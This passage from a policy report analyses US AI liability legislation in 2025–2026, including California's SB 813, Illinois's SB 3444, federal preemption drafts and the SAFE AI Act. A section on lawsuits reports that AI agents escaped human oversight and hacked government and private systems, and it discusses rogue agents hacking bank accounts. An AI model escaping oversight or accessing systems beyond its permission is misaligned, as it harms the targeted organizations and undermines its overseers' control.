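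The bill's supporters mostly emphasized speed and expertise instead. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote that AI changes too unpredictably for traditional agencies to regulate it well, while independent specialists could keep standards current. Fathom later compared certifiers to the private boards that set accounting standards and to LEED, a certification for environmentally friendly buildings. Those examples show that private organizations can write widely accepted standards, but LEED certification does not prevent someone injured by an unsafe building from suing.

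Consumer Attorneys of California argued that good certification needed no special legal protection. A developer could already tell a court that it had followed a certifier's rules, and the court could treat those rules as the standard of care if they were sound. The association saw no reason for injured people to lose their claims if the rules were poor. The committee's staff added that certification might attract developers even without legal protection, because business customers, consumers and government buyers would trust a certified product more.

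Some people who generally want less regulation also had doubts. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warns legislators against deciding too early what rules should exist and who should judge whether companies are acting in good faith.

### Who supported and opposed SB 813

Fathom was the only organization that registered support for the bill in April 2025. The committee also counted 21 individual supporters but did not name them. Seven organizations opposed the bill, for two largely separate sets of reasons.

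| Opponents | Main objections that the committee quoted |
|---|---|
| Consumer Attorneys of California | Injured people would lose their claims |
| TechEquity Action, Children's Advocacy Institute, California Initiative for Technology & Democracy | The shield would reward carelessness, and private bodies would do the state's job |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet | Unclear criteria, the wrong state agency, too little industry involvement, and duplication of existing standards bodies |
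| Chamber of Progress | None quoted |

TechEquity and its two allies objected that the timing rule made the shield broader. A developer would have kept its defense as long as the certificate was still valid on the day of the accident, even if the attorney general had already moved against the certifier or the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate. Their letter covered everyday and catastrophic harms, and they wanted the state simply to regulate AI as it does other dangerous products. The Children's Advocacy Institute was also co-sponsoring AB 316, the bill against the autonomy defense, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

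Business groups opposed the bill even though it offered companies immunity. In the passages the committee quoted, they did not object to the shield itself. The Chamber said the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, preferred established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Companies may also have feared that voluntary standards written without them would become the measure of careful behavior even for developers that never sought a certificate.

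The Future of Life Institute, Encode, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the main catastrophic-risk groups, do not appear on either side in the April 2025 or January 2026 lists. The committee quoted the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but only as background. Encode and the Secure AI Project were working on SB 53 in 2025 and may have had too few staff to work on SB 813 as well. The four groups may also have disagreed with one another about SB 813, which combined the outside inspections they favored with a liability shield they may have disliked.

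Of all the bills in this period, SB 813 gave catastrophic-risk groups the clearest chance to gain safety inspections in exchange for limiting other people's right to sue. None of these groups publicly supported it. Their silence left only trial lawyers and present-harm groups on record defending victims' claims, but it does not show that the catastrophic-risk groups rejected the exchange on principle. Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, voted for the amended SB 813 in committee, where it passed 10–0.

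### How SB 813 lost its shield

The bill did not leave the Senate Appropriations Committee in 2025. Plural Policy, a bill-tracking site, shows that the bill still contained the presumption at that stage. McNerney rewrote it on January 5, 2026. Under the rewrite, a new AI standards commission, instead of the attorney general, would designate the certifiers, now called independent verification organizations.

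The liability clause seems to have disappeared in the same rewrite. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) summarizes the January version without mentioning protection from lawsuits. Its cost estimate still refers to a rebuttable presumption, but staff apparently copied the estimate from the previous year, since it also assumes that the Department of Justice would choose the certifiers.

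McNerney had several reasons to drop the clause. The Judiciary Committee's staff had criticized it at length, and consumer groups and trial lawyers had opposed it. In June 2025, Governor Newsom's expert panel had also recommended independent evaluation of AI, which gave McNerney a way to promote SB 813 without the shield. No public statement shows which reason mattered most.

The original opponents were all still on the list in January, along with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation of new technology. The consumer groups may have distrusted the new version too, or staff may have carried their names over from the year before. TechNet now complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives," and developers had indeed lost their main financial reason to seek certification.

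According to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*, the Senate passed the bill 31–7 on January 27. In June, MLex (2026) reported that McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan were amending SB 813 to work with AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's bill on standards for AI auditors. Bauer-Kahan also wrote the discrimination bills AB 2930 and AB 1018. Her committee, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, considered SB 813 on July 1, according to its *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The final version dropped the proposed commission and gave the work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

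OpenAI supported the revised approach. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* lists a framework for independent safety assessments among the four California proposals the company endorsed. Some business opposition continued. BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued that the state should first decide where AI needed independent verification. It also worried that customers and regulators would come to expect a state-designated auditor even where another safeguard would work better.

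Both houses approved the final text on August 30. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* gives the Assembly vote as 53–4, while LegiScan's *CA SB813* gives it as 67–6, presumably because members added their votes after the announcement. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 37–0. Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom was still the sponsor, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, even though the bill no longer offered its original exchange.

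The law does not require anyone to hire an auditor, and the state has until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors will qualify. Only one sentence of the law deals with injury suits. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an auditor examined it under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." The final version of SB 1047 used almost the same words for a developer's safety plan.

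In the pedestrian case, the developer could therefore tell the jury about its audit, and the family could reply that the audit had missed an obvious fault. This is close to what Consumer Attorneys of California had said courts could do without a new law. The clause might help the family if the auditor had found the fault and the developer had ignored it. Developers that choose not to follow a standard still have some protection, because failing to meet one does not by itself make them liable.

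The law only partly addresses the risk of lax auditors. A company may pay the auditor that examines it, but the fee cannot depend on the result. An auditor that wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient. But a favorable audit no longer defeats a lawsuit, so a lenient audit is worth much less to the company.

### Immunity for the largest disasters

In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in the Illinois General Assembly. It shielded developers differently from the original SB 813.

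| Term | California SB 813, April 2025 | Illinois SB 3444, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Any personal injury or property damage | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from certain causes |
| Who receives protection | Developers, businesses and users | Frontier developers |
| Who judges whether the product is safe | A private certifier | The developer |
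| Main condition | A valid certificate on the day of the injury | A published safety plan and a report on the model |
| Conduct that loses the protection | Intentional misconduct | Intentional or reckless conduct |

The shield in Illinois's SB 3444 covered only disasters caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. It would not have applied if a criminal had used a model to attack a hospital network, however many patients died. It also would not have blocked most suits over everyday harm, including suits like the one that a school shooting victim's family was pursuing against OpenAI in May 2026 over advice ChatGPT had allegedly given the shooter.

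In the earlier case of the pathogen that killed 200 people, the developer had kept its promises but used a poor test. The families could still sue for negligence under SB 53, but under SB 3444 they would have lost unless they showed that the developer had been reckless. SB 3444 required the plan to describe the developer's tests but set no quality standard.

Even this condition was easy to satisfy. A developer had to follow its plan only until it released the model, so it could have stopped monitoring for misuse afterward and kept the shield. It did not need a new plan or report if it reasonably concluded that a new model's risks did not differ materially from those of one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar plan could also qualify by agreeing to follow European Union safety rules or by letting a federal agency test its models. In *Recognition of International and Federal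 AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) had asked Newsom on OpenAI's behalf to accept similar alternatives to California's own rules.

The threshold could have reduced a developer's liability when more people died. If the pathogen had killed 99 people and injured no one else, their families could have sued, and at $5 million per death the developer might have owed $495 million, but it might have owed nothing if 100 people had died.

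Damages do little to deter disasters larger than a company can pay for, such as a $100 billion disaster, and a defender of the bill could make that argument. But the shield started at $1 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford. The bill would have removed the threat of damages for many disasters that this threat could still deter. In return, the public would have received a safety plan designed by the developer.

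*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable regardless of their state of mind, so a rule that excused everything short of recklessness set the bar "very low." Gabriel Weil, who had proposed strict liability for AI and worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible."

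### OpenAI and Anthropic in Illinois

The two companies took opposite sides at first. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI." An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic announced its opposition to SB 3444 in April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state government relations, said that a transparency law should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." This was consistent with the company's 2024 proposal that SB 1047 hold a developer partly liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. SB 3444 would have shielded a developer with a poor plan as long as it followed that plan. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, and Munis describes the dispute as part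 of a long-running feud.

Anthropic instead supported Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3261, which would have required frontier developers and large chatbot companies to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report serious incidents. Munis reports that the bill would also have made developers liable for severe harm to children, but Cutinello mentions only the plans and reports.

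The Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53, supported SB 3261 from the start. At the April hearing, its policy director, Scott Wisor, told senators that at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide. He then said at least three leading developers had acknowledged their models might help novices build biological weapons. He made both points in support of regulation in general, and neither concerned the shield. His testimony shows a group focused on catastrophic risk also citing present harms, much as TechEquity and its allies had warned of catastrophe in their letter on SB 813.

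The sharpest public criticism from the catastrophic-risk side came from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, formerly the Legal Priorities Project. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that he called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time." Neither Munis nor Cutinello mentions a union, civil-rights organization or trial lawyers' group that took a position on the bill. The shield covered only catastrophes, so most of those groups' members and clients had little to lose from it directly.

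Illinois senators were also considering bills that would have increased liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), another of Edly-Allen's bills, would have let people sue AI developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican, wanted to make companies liable when a chatbot's wrong or dangerous information caused physical or financial harm. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, opposed a third bill that would have defined AI as a product. It argued that liability for what AI systems produce would violate the public's First Amendment right to receive information.

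OpenAI changed its position in May. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate, its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer said, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said the company had supported the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and had been silent about the safe harbor.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 required developers to publish a safety plan only if they wanted immunity, and it set no penalty for those that published nothing. Without the shield, the bill contained almost nothing for OpenAI to support except the idea of matching national standards. More likely, the company had found the shield acceptable until it attracted so much criticism. Whatever the reason, Niedermeyer's statement left the bill without its most important backer.

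The Illinois Senate extended the deadline for SB 3444 several times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, which Transformer describes as a continuation of SB 3261. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6.

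SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and have outside auditors check every year that they follow them. Illinois adopted the audits that Wiener and Bores had removed from their bills, without offering developers immunity in return. The law also gave injured people no new right to sue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the audits begin in 2028 and that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

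That spring, Connecticut's legislature also passed HB 5222, a bill to create a voluntary pilot program for independent verification organizations. Transformer's short description of the bill doesn't mention protection from lawsuits.

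## Federal preemption and the return of liability in Congress

Congress can override state law on almost any commercial subject, a power known as preemption. From 2025, some members of Congress and President Trump tried to use it against state AI laws, which put SB 53 and the RAISE Act at risk. Negligence claims against AI developers also rest on state law, so a federal ban on state AI laws could, depending on its wording, have ended many ordinary injury suits in every state.

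By late 2026 the leading federal bills had moved away from preempting stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to regulate frontier AI and finds that none would preempt such laws, which it calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." One of the three, a draft of the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to third parties.

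### The moratorium and the presidential order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The bill included civil liability among the requirements that states could not impose on AI systems, except under generally applicable laws that treated AI the same as other systems with comparable functions.

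California's general duty of care would probably have passed that test, because it applies to carmakers and AI companies alike. Two laws the state enacted later that year that help private plaintiffs would have been less likely to pass it. SB 243 creates a right to sue only over companion chatbots, and AB 316 removes a defense only when the defendant built, modified or used AI.

Supreme Court precedent left some doubt about whether even ordinary suits could proceed under the moratorium. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the court held that a federal ban on certain state laws and regulations did not block a common-law injury claim over a boat propeller. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices did block common-law claims. The moratorium used both kinds of wording, so AI companies could at least have argued that it blocked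 suits over a model's design.

A fact sheet on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, probably written by its Democratic members, took the broad view, warning that chatbots could give minors sexual material or dangerous advice and that the chatbots' makers would be immune from state child-protection laws and lawsuits. The warning was well founded for children's online safety statutes but more doubtful for negligence suits.

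Senators tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years and exempting some child-safety laws, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

Trump tried a different approach on December 11, 2025, signing an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money, and asked for a draft federal law. According to the National Law Review, the order described state laws as "cumbersome" and "onerous" and promised a "minimally burdensome national standard."

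The order does not mention negligence or product liability. Its list of subjects that the proposed federal law should leave to the states includes child safety and data centers but not general tort law. The omission mattered less than it would have in a statute, because a president cannot repeal state law by order. SB 53 stayed in force and injured people kept their claims, subject to any later decision by Congress or a court.

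### Preemption with a federal standard attached

The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The proposals that followed in 2026 paired preemption with federal measures, and two of them expressly protected existing injury claims.

| Proposal | State frontier laws such as SB 53 | Existing injury claims | Offered in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Preserved only if the law treats AI like comparable systems | Nothing |
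| Presidential order, December 2025 | Exposed to federal lawsuits and funding threats | Not mentioned | A future national standard |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft, March 2026 | Blocked where they cover catastrophic risk | Preserved | A duty of care and new rights to sue |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Largely blocked for three years | Preserved, including product liability | Federal oversight of frontier models |

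The first of the 2026 drafts came from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft would have required developers and businesses that deploy AI to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Federal officials, states and private individuals could each have sued under at least one part of it. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* quotes a savings clause for "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law."

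Under the draft, the patient's family in the earlier hospital example would have kept its negligence claim and might have gained a federal one. California would have lost its power to make the developer publish a plan for catastrophic risks. The draft would have replaced that power with mandatory federal evaluations. A developer that refused to take part could have owed at least $1 million a day, and $1 million is the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

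Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to a Q&A from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), states could still have regulated what happens after a developer deploys a model. They would also have kept product-liability claims, other common-law remedies, and general laws on civil rights, labor and consumer privacy.

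The dividing line at deployment would have affected the two constituencies' laws differently. SB 243 regulates chatbots already in use, so it would probably have survived. SB 53's safety plans mostly concern what a developer does before release, so they fell on the preempted side of the line, although its incident-reporting rule had a better chance of surviving. A discrimination law like AB 1018, which required developers to test their software, could have been partly preempted.

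So both drafts would have hurt the catastrophic-risk groups more than the trial lawyers or unions. They would have displaced the frontier laws that the catastrophic-risk groups had just won, while leaving people injured by AI free to sue under general law. Yet some present-harm groups were at least as hostile to the drafts as the catastrophic-risk groups, which would be surprising if each group had cared only about its own laws.

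### Who would trade state laws for federal ones

Public Citizen, a consumer organization, called the June draft a "disastrous proposal" that large technology companies were celebrating. Its policy counsel, J.B. Branch, complained that the bill did nothing about algorithmic discrimination, consumer fraud, AI companions or young people's mental health, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. He said that states had led in addressing these harms and that Congress was proposing "to take those tools away."

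Trahan's office had a fair answer to the last point, since the draft preserved state laws on the use of AI and general consumer and civil-rights law. Branch's stronger objection was that states would have to defer to federal testing and oversight that did not yet exist. During the three years of preemption, a state could have lost its safety rules before the federal replacement worked.

Some people concerned with catastrophe found the offer more tempting. *Congress moves at tech pace* called the 269-page draft "the best AI bill that Congress hasn't introduced yet." Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to back preemption. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, led her to support the draft, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

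In its commentary, the institute considered the draft the best federal safety framework so far but thought the preemption, as written, made it worse than no bill at all. A group that thinks this way might accept preemption if the federal standard were strong enough, whereas Public Citizen also wanted protection against everyday harms, which no frontier standard would cover.

Other safety advocates rejected the draft. Roll Call reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes two critics of the trade, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which focuses mainly on advanced AI. Opposition therefore came from both constituencies, though those most willing to bargain seem to have been on the catastrophic-risk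 side.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's rules on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. Trahan's revised version no longer preempts stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it, although Trahan has said the two are still talking. His absence suggests that giving up preemption may have lost the bill Republican support, but he may have had other objections.

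The idea returned in a September draft of a Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block dangerous models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care would leave injured people better off only if they could sue over a breach and keep their existing claims. If only a federal agency could enforce it, they would gain little more than evidence for a negligence suit.

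Later that autumn, safety advocates directed much of their anger at Anthropic. On October 16 Politico published a federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim links to critics including Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, the law professor who doubts that strict liability would deter the largest disasters. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

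### Shared and parallel letters

In 2025 the moratorium's opponents mostly wrote separate letters. In May, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress organized a letter from more than 140 organizations, including the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, and the Alphabet Workers Union. The signers complained that under the moratorium a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm without having to answer to lawmakers or the public. Encode gathered other letters from organizations and parents. The unions and safety groups that signed different letters all opposed the moratorium, but they did not necessarily agree on anything else.

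A letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, is better evidence of an alliance, because its twenty signatories include consumer, child-safety and catastrophic-risk organizations. It went to the Senate's leaders on September 16, two days after the report of the Senate draft.

| Type of group | Signers |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Future of Life Institute, Encode AI, Secure AI Project, FAR.AI, The Alliance for Secure AI |
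| Consumers and open government | Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Demand Progress Action, Common Cause, Issue One |
| Children and families | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Institute for Family Studies |
| Corporate and economic power | The Tech Oversight Project, Economic Security Project Action |
| Other | Americans for Responsible Innovation, CommonDefense.us, Humans in Control |
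| Civil rights, labor or trial lawyers | None |

The signers asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that would let states go further. They warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." Bores and four people who work on AI safety or policy also signed as individuals.

The letter does not mention damages or the right to sue, even though Consumer Reports had led the 2024 campaign to restore a private right of action to California's discrimination bill. It puts catastrophic risk first, describing advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence. Whistleblower protections and safety rules for children's chatbots appear near the end, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention." Common Sense Media and Public Citizen accepted that order of priorities, at least for a letter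 about frontier AI.

Unions and civil-rights groups had less reason to sign the letter, which was not about hiring software or workplace surveillance. The June draft, the most detailed preemption proposal that summer, would also have left general labor and civil-rights laws in force. Some of these groups may never have been invited to sign. Their absence shows that the coalition against a complete ban on state AI laws, the widest of 2025, did not simply become a coalition for frontier regulation.

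### Lawsuits as a substitute for rules

Liability first returned to Congress through cases of everyday harm. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product-liability law to AI. The bill's findings, as published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, cite teenagers who died "after being exploited by an artificial intelligence chatbot."

The bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about a product, with strict liability for some claims. It would cover any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The teenagers' families could therefore have used the bill. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability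 Standards for AI Systems* warns that applying new liability to past conduct raises questions of fairness and due process.

A year later, liability gained a second group of supporters after AI agents misbehaved. During the summer of 2026, several AI systems escaped human oversight, and some broke into other organizations' computers. OpenAI's agents accessed Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack an Education Department website. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reported on October 1 that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking.

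These cases expose a gap in existing law. The main federal hacking statute punishes intentional access, and it is not clear that a developer intended access if its agent broke into a computer without being told to. Negligence law does not require intent, but it may not help a hacked company that has lost only data, business and money. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the senators who favored liability thought it would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks.

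The Trump administration also took up liability that month. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration's "embrace of legal liability" as a way to enforce AI safety. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubted that American law covered rogue agents.

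This position is awkward for a president who had set out to clear away state AI laws, because most injury suits depend on state law. If preemption covered negligence and product liability, few lawsuits would remain. The administration could be consistent if it wanted to preempt only statutes written for AI, as the March and June drafts mostly would have done. It also soon stopped relying on lawsuits alone, and by early December the White House's task force on superintelligence had ordered frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year.

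On October 7 Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harmed them (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks the same day (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Trahan kept liability and frontier oversight in separate bills, so Congress could pass one without the other.

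### The SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act would combine federal preemption and liability in one bill. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft. The table compares the Act with the other two main proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them.

| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
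|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main control | Binding standards, with power to block a release | A license before release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal standards |
| Developer's liability to outsiders | Yes, for a model's unintended actions | Not described | Not described; Trahan's CLAIM Act draft is separate |
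| Stronger state laws | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE draft's liability rules ambitious. The rules would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (people other than the developer and the user). The clearest case is the earlier example in which a user tells a model only to make money, and it hacks into the bank accounts of strangers who had no dealings with the developer.

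Whether the rule covers the hospital case depends on whose intentions count. The criminal wanted the network to fail, so the model did what its user intended but not what the developer intended. If only the developer's intentions count, the rule covers nearly all misuse, as the California Chamber of Commerce had feared SB 1047 would. If the user's intentions count too, the patient's family would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

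The rule would do less for people harmed by AI in everyday life. A teenager who died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot was its user, so the family might not count as third parties. A hiring program that turns down an applicant is doing what its maker designed it to do, and it may not be a frontier model. The rule is much better suited to the rogue agents of 2026 than to the harms that civil-rights and child-safety groups had spent years fighting.

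The bill also reflects the limits of damages as a deterrent. A developer that could never pay for a $100 billion disaster would still have to pass government tests before releasing its model. The threat of damages would matter for smaller accidents that the developer could pay for. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The sponsors have said much more about testing than about compensation. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Maloy praises "an outside set of eyes" and the room left for Utah to make its own rules. None of the three sponsors mentions lawsuits by injured people.

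Advocates' preferences are harder to match to particular bills. Hashim and colleagues do not name any organization that backs the SAFE draft's liability terms or the MONITOR Act's licenses. The September letter's 20 signers call for independent audits and for binding government standards, which the SAFE draft includes and the revised FRONTIER Act lacks. They do not say in the letter whether they also want developers to pay damages.

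The Future of Life Institute clearly supports liability. Its model bill on catastrophic harm would allow class actions, bar companies from forcing victims into private arbitration, and give people six years from discovering an injury to sue. It would also void contracts that make other businesses cover a frontier developer's losses. The institute signed the September letter too, so it also supports testing.

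A year before publishing that letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation examined liability in *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025). The paper compares the threat of damages, the "stick," with immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices, the "carrot." The September letter asks Congress to make the audits mandatory and offers companies no immunity in return.
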